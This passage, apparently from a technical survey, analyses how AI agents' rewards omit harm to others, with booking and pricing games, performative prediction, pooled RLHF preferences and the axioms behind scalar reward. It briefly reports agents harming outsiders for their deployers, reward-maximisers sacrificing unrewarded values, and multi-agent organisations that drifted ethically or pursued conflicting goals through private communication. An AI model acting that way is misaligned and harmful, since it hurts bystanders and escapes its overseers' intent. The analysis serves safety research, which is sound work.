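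The deployer gains sales, votes or attention that its rival loses. Customers who buy the wrong product are also harmed, as are voters and readers who believe false claims. El and Zou note that the deployer usually pays for such harm only if it is legally liable. Competition discourages restraint, because a seller that doesn't train its model loses customers to one that does. If both sellers train in the same way, each again wins half the customers, but the additional false claims remain. The reward reflects the audience's preferences, because the audience chooses the winner, but not the harm it suffers from believing a false message.

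## How an agent's reward leaves out harm to others

Misled voters, overcharged buyers and diners without a table all suffer losses that no agent's reward includes. How much this matters depends on how an agent's gain from changing its policy compares with what everyone else gains or loses from that change.

### The missing term

Let $\theta_i$ be the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy, and let $X$ be the outsiders' payoff. Welfare is then $W = \sum_j V_j + X$, and a change in $\theta_i$ affects it in two ways:

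$$\nabla_{\theta_i} W = \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i} V_i}_{\text{what the agent follows}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} V_j + \nabla_{\theta_i} X}_{\text{missing term}}$$

An agent that learns from its own reward responds only to the first part. In the single-round booking game, suppose agent 1 is aggressive with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. The payoff table gives

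$$V_1 = 3 + 2p - 3q - pq, \qquad V_2 = 3 - 3p + 2q - pq, \qquad X = -2p - 2q$$

Differentiating by $p$ recovers the gains and losses already read off the payoff table, and adding up everyone's except agent 1's gives the missing term:

| Rival | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outsiders | Missing term | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained ($q = 0$) | +2 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| Aggressive ($q = 1$) | +1 | −4 | −2 | −6 | −5 |

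Starting from mutual restraint, agent 1 learns from the +2 and becomes more aggressive, while welfare falls by 3.

Leaving the effect on others out of an agent's reward does damage only when that effect has the opposite sign to the agent's own gain and is larger in size. In the pricing example, the omission is harmless. A seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 gains 7.5 per 100 customers, while its rival loses 13.7 and buyers gain 13.0. The net effect on others is only about −0.7, so a selfish seller and a seller that cared about welfare would both make the cut.

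### The price of anarchy

To compare whole outcomes, researchers often use the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. If we leave out the diners, the booking game's price of anarchy is $6/2 = 3$. With the diners included it is $6/(-2) = -3$, which has no sensible interpretation. The table varies how much the diners lose for each aggressive agent:

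| Diners' loss per aggressive agent | Equilibrium welfare | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 8 |
| 200 | −398 | −0.015 | 404 |

The difference between best and worst rises steadily with the harm, so it is the better measure when welfare can be negative. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to each agent's payoff in every outcome does not change their incentives, but it lowers the ratio in the first row from 3 to 1.18 and leaves the difference at 4.

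Both measures use the worst equilibrium. In the repeated booking game with a discount factor above 1/2, the difference per round is still 8, even though permanent restraint is also an equilibrium.

### Rewards that omit some of what people value

An agent can damage what its reward omits even if it has no rival. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled one designer and one agent under these assumptions:

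- The designer values $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The agent's reward rises with each attribute that it covers, but it covers fewer than $L$.
- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them. Formally, a state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The agent keeps increasing its reward until it approaches the highest feasible value.

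The first theorem is that if the agent's changes to the world settle down, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward covers. This would increase its reward, so the changes would not yet have settled down. The agent would do this even without any hostility towards the omitted attribute, because lowering it frees resources.

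This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. For example, suppose a designer values confirmed seats $x$ and diners' access to tables $y$. The designer's utility is $4x + y$, the feasible combinations satisfy $x^2 + y \leq 10$ with $x$ at least 0, and the reward covers only $x$. The world starts at $x = 0$ and $y = 10$, with a utility of 10. Moving resources from $y$ to $x$ first helps, and utility reaches 14 at $x = 2$. After that each further seat costs the diners more than it is worth, but the agent continues until $y$ reaches its floor:

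| Floor for $y$ | Final $x$ | Designer's final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| −6 | 4 | 10 |
| −90 | 10 | −50 |
| −990 | 31.6 | −864 |

The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ to the designer is closed and bounded. This means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any $u$ and any incomplete reward, the final utility is at most $u$ if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof extends the earlier argument and starts from a state with the highest reward in the set. The agent can still increase its reward by lowering the omitted attribute and raising a covered one, so it ends up outside the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition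 the guarantee of unlimited loss fails.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. If the example's limit were $x + y \leq 10$ and the designer's utility were $2x + y$, every unit taken from the diners would produce seats worth twice as much, and omitting $y$ would never lower the designer's utility.

The result also depends on every attribute competing for resources. In practice, some attributes support each other. A clean kitchen can improve both a restaurant's profit and its diners' health, so an agent that maximised profit would protect health to some extent even if its reward didn't include health. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that the agent can always lower one attribute without giving up any of another.

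Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only advertising revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls, and the same happens when they reward any other pair of attributes.

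They consider two remedies. The first is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in its reward is then a real gain, but the agent has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. The second is for the designer to keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and sacrifices omitted attributes only when it gains something in return. If that last condition fails, the designer's safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

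### Complete rewards with the wrong weights

Even a reward that covers everything people value can do harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the model to agents that care about every attribute but trade them off at different rates from the designer. They assume that the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, so the relevant states are those on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. They prove that some reward of this kind leads the agent to an outcome worth $\eta$ or less if and only if some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less.

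Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose the owner values $2s + m$, where $s$ is satisfaction and $m$ is meals, and the budget limits them to $s^2 + m^2 \leq 100$. The best outcome is worth 22.4 to the owner. An agent that reversed the weights and maximised $s + 2m$ would reach an outcome worth 17.9, a fifth less. A more distorted reward, though still increasing in both attributes, could lead the agent to produce 10 units of meals and no satisfaction, which is worth 10.

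As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that such rewards exist but not how likely training is to produce them. The worst cases also require fairly extreme distortions. The result still matters for any proposal to fix a reward by adding what it left out, because the designer also has to get the relative weights roughly right.

### Predictions that change what they predict

These models assume that the designer's knowledge of the world stays valid while the agent acts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely.

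Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best possible one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error once its own influence is counted:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

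Here $\ell$ is the error on one data point $Z$. Their example is a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With μ and ε both equal to 0.2:

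| Model | θ | Predicted heads when $X = 1$ | Actual heads after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest error makes inaccurate predictions. It exaggerates the coin's bias because doing so makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. An objective that rewards accuracy can therefore reward a model for changing the outcome it predicts.

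In game-theoretic terms, a stable model and its data are like policies at a Nash equilibrium, since each is a response to the other. The optimal model is like a leader that commits first and allows for the reaction. In this example, repeated retraining leads to the stable model, with θ going from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248 and on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is suitably curved and the data do not react too strongly, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on how the data react and shows that any online algorithm with vanishing external regret reaches stability.

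A stable outcome can still harm people. If high interest rates cause the defaults that the bank predicts, its model can be both stable and accurate while it harms borrowers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues that describes a similar loop in predictive policing. More police in an area record more crime there, and a model trained on those records sends still more police, even if each record is accurate.

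### The train-test-deploy gap

Trivedi and colleagues extend the idea from single predictions to agents that act over time among others who respond strategically. They call the drop in a policy's return, from $J_{\text{train}}$ on historical data to $J_{\text{deploy}}$ once others have responded, the train-test-deploy gap.

They also argue that optimisation can undermine itself, because the more an agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. If a booking agent is aggressive with probability $p$ and its rival responds by being aggressive with probability $q(p)$, the chain rule separates the two effects on the agent's return:

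$$\frac{d}{dp}\, J_{\text{deploy}}\big(p, q(p)\big) = \underbrace{\partial_p J_{\text{deploy}}}_{\text{rival stays the same}} + \underbrace{q'(p)\; \partial_q J_{\text{deploy}}}_{\text{rival responds}}$$

Suppose booking agent 1 is aggressive with probability $p$ and trains on records of a restrained rival, but after release the rival becomes aggressive with probability $q = kp$. Agent 1's training return, $3 + 2p$, always rises with aggression, but its return after deployment is $3 + 2p - 3kp - kp^2$. With $k = 0.5$, the deployment return peaks at 3.125 when $p = 0.5$ and falls back to 3 at full aggression, where the training return is 5. With $k = 1$, it falls throughout, from 3 to 1. Compared with full restraint, training that pushed $p$ to its maximum would gain nothing when $k = 0.5$ and lose two thirds of the return when $k = 1$.

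The response term measures how other people's reactions affect the agent's own return, so a selfish agent with enough foresight would take it into account. That agent would still ignore the term missing from the welfare calculation, which is the harm its policy does to the diners.

The two faults can even point in opposite directions. In the differentiated market, a seller that charges 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473 earns about 11.8 per 100 customers. If the rival responds by also raising its price to 1.925, the seller earns 33.7, so the gap is −21.9. The deployer earns more than expected, while buyers lose 38.8 compared with the competitive price.

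Trivedi and colleagues give several examples of such responses. Junior radiologists who learn from AI-annotated scans may come to share the system's blind spots, while their seniors lose practice and catch fewer of the errors the system misses. Insurers that monitor driving change how their customers drive, which changes the risks they are pricing. Studies of GPS users and of writers with predictive text find changes in skill or style, but they don't measure how much a deployed system's performance suffers.

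Deploying an agent can also move a society from one equilibrium to another. Trivedi and colleagues define equilibrium selection risk as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. This measure, like the difference used above, also works when welfare is negative. If a new agent tipped the repeated booking game from permanent restraint to permanent aggression, the risk would be 8 per round. It would be 4 under one of their suggested measures of welfare, which adds up only the players' returns.

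### Whether aligned agents make an aligned group

The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* warns that making individual AI systems reliable is not enough to avoid all the risks of AI. Großmann makes the stronger claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that a guarantee about each agent does not carry over to the group, nor a guarantee about the group to the society in which it operates.

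Whether this is true depends on what the agents are aligned with. If each is aligned with its own deployer, the booking game is a clear example, because two perfectly loyal agents reach the worst outcome.

The case is weaker if every agent's reward is welfare itself, $W$. Let $\pi^*$ be the combination of policies that maximizes $W$. No agent can raise $W$ by changing its policy, so $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium. In the booking game it is the only one, because $W = 6 - 3p - 3q - 2pq$ falls with either agent's aggression. But other games with a shared reward also have bad equilibria, because agents whose interests don't conflict can still fail to coordinate. In Nash's matching game, for example, two agents that follow different conventions both get −10.

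Großmann cites experiments that suggest further problems. Shen and colleagues (2026) built multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, and found that the organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies are evidence that today's safety training does not reliably hold when agents interact, but they do not prove that alignment cannot carry over from individual agents to a group.

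Harm can also come solely from the number of agents acting. One AI-written comment on a proposed regulation does no damage, but public bodies rely on comments taking time to write, which limits how many they receive. Many agents that each file a few comments could overwhelm them, and a test of one agent would not detect this problem.

Großmann argues that aligning the group only moves the problem to the group's interactions with people and institutions. The objection is fair when a guarantee covers only the agents, but less persuasive when it covers everyone affected, which in the booking example means the two agents and the diners.

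### Training on pooled preferences

Designers rarely write a language model's reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model on their pooled choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if these people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises an implicit combination of their preferences instead of society's.

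*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses who gains and who loses from pooled training. The paper represents each person's preferences as weights on features of the responses, and measures a person's welfare relative to a model that picks between responses at random. It proves that if training and deployment involve the same questions, pooled training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by choosing a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. Pooled training therefore reflects how many people prefer each answer, but largely not how strongly they prefer it.

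Suppose two labellers slightly prefer answer A, by 1 unit each, a third prefers answer B by 4 units, and all three label consistently. The model learns to choose A two thirds of the time:

| | Each A supporter | B supporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled training | +0.17 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Always B (highest total) | −0.5 | +2 | +1 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues define the participation alignment externality of one person on another as the change in the second person's welfare when the developer includes the first person's data:

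$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\text{trained with } n) - U_m(\text{trained without } n)$$

Without one of the A supporters, the model would choose each answer half the time and everybody would score 0. That supporter's participation raises the other A supporter's score by 0.17 and lowers the B supporter's by 0.67. These externalities pass from one labeller to another through the model, whereas those of the booking agents come from the agents' own actions.

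They also define a marginal version, the effect on total welfare of giving one person's answer to one question slightly more weight. Pooled training makes these effects average zero. The best weighting would make every effect zero, because otherwise the developer could raise welfare by shifting weight towards the answers with a positive effect.

They then estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Pooled training left some of them worse off than random choice would have. Some were also worse off under the policy with the highest total welfare, as the A supporters are in the example, so pooling is not the only cause. Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare removed the harm but lowered average welfare. The same method can be applied to groups by averaging their members' preferences, and a group with strong minority preferences is especially likely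 to be harmed.

The estimates for particular pairs of people are much less certain. When the researchers randomly split each person's answers in half and estimated the externalities from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39 for the language-model data, compared with 0.90 for a dataset on kidney allocation. None of these calculations includes people who neither label responses nor have anyone to represent them, such as the diners.

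### Adding the harm to the reward

Defenders of scalar reward would handle most of these examples by measuring the harm, giving it a weight and subtracting it from the reward, which leaves a single number. In the booking game, suppose an agent's reward subtracts $\lambda$ times everyone else's losses. Aggression against a restrained rival gains the agent 2 and makes the others lose 5, so restraint is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Against an aggressive rival, $\lambda$ only has to exceed 1/6. The designer could underestimate the harm by half and still get the right behaviour, so a reward can work well even if its weights are imperfect. Taxes and transfers between agents follow the same principle.

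The answer works against both the theorem on omitted attributes and the pooled-training example. The theorem assumes that the reward leaves something out, and in the example a different weighting of the same labels would give a better result. Both problems come from the content of the reward and have nothing to do with its number of dimensions.

The main reply is that designers often don't know what harm a system will do until they deploy it. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) explains that data on how people respond exist only for models already deployed, so predicting the response to a new one requires extrapolation. Trivedi and colleagues add that people may react to the prediction itself, and that the possible combinations of reactions are too numerous to model. Großmann suggests that a system may also change the values by which people judge it. If AI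 systems gradually make people more comfortable with delegating decisions, a penalty for harm that the designer set before deployment may no longer reflect what anyone wants.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer with a true reward function $r^*$ over outcomes and an agent that maximises an approximation $\hat{r}$. Whether through code, written principles or human comparisons, the designer must supply at least as many bits as $\hat{r}$ contains about $r^*$ (their mutual information). They argue that for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward based on outcomes, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractically large number of bits. This conclusion depends on their assumption that maximising an arbitrary reward usually leads to much worse results than acting at random. They also show that an agent with suitably limited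 capabilities can produce good outcomes from the same imperfect reward.

This reply is a strong objection to the idea that a designer can list every harm in advance and assign each a penalty, but it does not support the claim that a single reward number is insufficient. A harm that nobody foresaw would also be missing from a list of ten rewards, because splitting the reward into ten parts adds no information about that harm.

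Some rewards leave out harms that are known or easy to foresee, because the deployer gains from the omission. Economists have long known that buyers lose when sellers raise prices together, and a designer of booking agents could easily foresee that phantom reservations leave diners without tables.

When harms really are unforeseeable, the designer has to deploy the system, observe the effects and revise the reward, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, so it looks for methods that need few deployments. Outsiders can bear part of that cost, since the designer learns from the diners' losses.

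## What a single number can and cannot express

Even a designer who foresaw every harm and every reaction would have to express the goal as a reward, and foresight doesn't help if the goal has too many dimensions for one number. Researchers now know fairly precisely which goals a scalar reward can express, and these depend largely on whether the reward can be based on past events.

### The reward hypothesis and its critics

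Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis, as Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, proposes that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. Even an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects might eventually learn to quarry stone or build a company. The paper distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. An agent could become very intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward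 could express what people want from it, so evidence that reward produces intelligence doesn't show that reward can express every goal.

Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and aversion to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a single number is a list of length one. They argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that no single number can represent the absolute priority of one objective over another.

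Some critics of scalar reward also appeal to biology. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. This is weaker evidence, because if the state includes the animal's hunger, one reward function can give food a different value at different times. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize scalar reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they accept that having several drives doesn't refute it.

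Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the weights change. For example, a booking agent that had learned about its earnings and the diners' losses separately could adopt a new penalty for harm without starting again, and could report which trade-off it had made. Their safety argument is that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. But adding a second reward for shells would not make the pebble collector safe, because a longer list of rewards can omit the same harms.

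### Five axioms for a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observation-action pairs, called transitions. Below, $A \succeq B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ means getting $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

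| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both |
| Transitivity | If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$ |
| Independence | $A \succeq B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If $A \succeq B \succeq C$, some $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C$ exactly as good as $B$ |
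| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a transition $t$ before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by $\gamma(t)$, which is between 0 and 1 |

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with an example of fruit. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the preferred option always has the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom, which concerns timing, is new. Preferences alone don't come with a strength, but a choice between gambles can reveal one. The axiom therefore requires indifference, written $\sim$, between two gambles. With $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, the requirement is

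$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$. Since $(1-p)/p = \gamma(t)$, taking expected utilities and rearranging gives $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ on its own. Then

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

This is the usual formula for a discounted return, except that the discount can differ between transitions. The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent it this way. The reward is called Markov because it depends only on the latest transition.

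### Rewards that remember

Suppose a booking agent's goal is to hold exactly one table. A history is worth 1 if it contains exactly one confirmed booking and 0 otherwise. If the agent has no booking, making one is better than making none, but if it already has one, making no more is better than making another. Adding a booking to the front of both histories therefore reverses the preference between them. To represent this reversal, $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −1, which the timing axiom excludes, so no Markov reward can express this goal.

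A single number still can if it depends on the whole history $h$. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition as the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The first booking earns 1, the second earns −1 and later ones earn 0. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, so the first four axioms are enough for a scalar reward of this kind. However, the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may need to remember everything that has happened. For this goal, adding a count of bookings to the state lets the reward depend only on the latest step again.

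This distinction explains many of the negative results. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some goals have no Markov reward and attributes all of these failures to the Markov restriction.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards can express risk aversion because they let rewards depend on different amounts of the history. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return prefers the certain 5, which gives 2.24 rather than 1.66. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce a curved utility like this one over all possible trajectories. Silver and colleagues allow the environment to compute rewards from the whole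 history, so their statement that rewards can represent risk aversion is also correct. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state reveals the path that led to it, but object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to use this.

Some goals concern what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state with no way back, but the same reward would be wrong in an environment with different routes. Bowling and colleagues' framework doesn't cover such goals directly, because the same history can occur in environments where different alternatives were possible.

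### Goals that memory cannot rescue

Other goals break one of the first four axioms, and a longer memory alone doesn't repair them.

Incomparable values violate completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan give happiness and justice as possible examples. Incomparability differs from indifference because someone indifferent between two options will prefer the first if it improves slightly, while someone who finds them incomparable may still have no preference.

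Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose a self-driving taxi must put any reduction in crash risk, however small, before any saving of time. A fast trip without a crash is better than a slow trip without one, and both are better than a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast trip and the crash to be exactly as good as the slow trip. But any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of a crash the gamble is simply the fast trip, which is better.

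A weighted reward can come close to giving avoiding crashes absolute priority over saving time. If a crash subtracts 1,000,000 from the reward and a minute saved adds 1, the taxi will accept an extra crash risk of just under one in a million to save a minute. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight produces the same best policy as the absolute priority. It doesn't produce the same ranking of all policies, and a new environment with smaller risks may need a larger weight.

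Limits on average risk break both independence and continuity. In the single-round booking game against a restrained rival, suppose a deployer wants the highest earnings that keep the diners' average loss to 1 or less:

| Policy | Average earnings | Diners' average loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Aggression | 5 | 2 | No |
| Coin toss between them | 4 | 1 | Yes |

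The deployer prefers restraint to aggression. Mixing each equally with restraint reverses that preference, because restraint mixed with restraint still earns 3, while aggression mixed with restraint earns 4 and stays within the limit. Continuity fails because any chance of aggression above one half exceeds the limit, so no mixture with a higher chance is exactly as good as restraint.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why goals with constraints challenge the reward hypothesis. If the diners' loss is subtracted from the agent's earnings, restraint, aggression and the coin toss all score 3. The coin toss is then one of the best policies, but so is constant aggression, which violates the limit.

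Penalties for variance cause a less obvious problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the timing axiom and propose adding memory to the state. Memory makes it possible to reward this policy, but the goal also violates the independence axiom. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain 1 scores 1, a certain 0 scores 0, and an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but its preference reverses when each is mixed equally with a certain 0.

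Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal ranks policies by several average returns, a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. They compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from similar assumptions about a group's preferences.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. A weaker test requires only that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, and a Markov reward can do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

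### When weighting loses the middle

Suppose a booking system can produce three outcomes, each a pair of benefits to early and late diners: $X = (10, 0)$, $Y = (0, 10)$ and $Z = (4, 4)$. Give early diners a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and late diners a weight of $1-w$. Then $X$ scores $10w$, $Y$ scores $10(1-w)$ and $Z$ always scores 4. Either $X$ or $Y$ scores at least 5, so $Z$ never scores highest under any fixed weighting.

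People often conclude that weighted rewards lose the middle of a trade-off curve. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a version of this as well known. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, repeat it as part of what they call the "scalar fallacy" in training language models. Whether it is true depends on what the designer wants to balance. Tossing a coin between $X$ and $Y$ gives both groups 5 on average:

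| Choice | Average outcome | Equal weighting | Worse of the two averages | Average of the worse benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y$ | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $Z$ | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we judge each option by the worse of the two groups' averages, the coin toss is best, and $Z$ is wasteful because both groups do better on average with the toss. But no scalar reward for these outcomes can rank the toss above both $X$ and $Y$, because its expected utility is halfway between theirs and so can't exceed the higher one.

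If each actual outcome is judged by the smaller of its two benefits, the coin toss is worth nothing, because one group always gets nothing. $Z$ is then best, and an ordinary scalar utility can express this by using that smaller benefit as the outcome's score. A weighted sum fails here because it is the wrong scalar. *gTLO* (2022) describes the same distinction. The scalarised expected return applies the formula to the average benefits, while the expected scalarised return applies it to each outcome and then averages the results.

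The common claim is therefore correct for averages if the agent can't randomise, because $Z$ then has no better alternative. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that with random policies, the set of achievable averages is a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid with no dents, and that varying the weights finds every policy on the trade-off curve. An average of (4, 4) isn't on that curve, because the toss beats it.

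With equal weights, though, $X$, $Y$ and every mixture of them tie, so the coin toss is not the only optimal policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that some deterministic policy is optimal for any weights, so a program can return $X$ or $Y$ and never the coin toss. The worse-average rule avoids this problem. It is also useful when a designer is unsure how the environment works. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the rule to several possible models of the environment, scoring each policy by its lowest return under any of them.

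Bao and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks a language model for code to analyse vulnerabilities. A model that complied unsafely half the time and refused half the time might look balanced on average, but each user gets only one response, so the better answer resembles $Z$, which is both reasonably useful and reasonably safe. Their criticism of weighted sums is justified in this case, but a scalar that scores each response by the lower of its usefulness and safety would also favour that answer. They tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and found that only 13.7% of the responses handled the prompt's conflict, disagreement or ambiguity well. They didn't compare training methods, so their results can't show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

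Memory matters again when benefits build up over time. If early diners have received 3 units and late diners 1, another unit for early diners adds nothing to the smaller total, while a unit for late diners adds 1, so the reward has to depend on the running totals. Skalse and Abate use a similar example to argue that the worse-average rule can require a policy that depends on the past. That is true if actual totals count, but if averages count, tossing a coin at every step does equally well without memory.

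### Vector rewards with thresholds

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studied goals that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The reward is a vector, or list of numbers, and a policy is acceptable if its return meets the minimum set for each number. If all the policies are deterministic, some vector reward can separate any acceptable set from any unacceptable set, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one.

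Miura's example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The two acceptable policies together then take each action in each state as often as the two unacceptable policies do, so both pairs have the same total return under any scalar Markov reward. If both acceptable policies met a minimum return, at least one unacceptable policy would meet it too.

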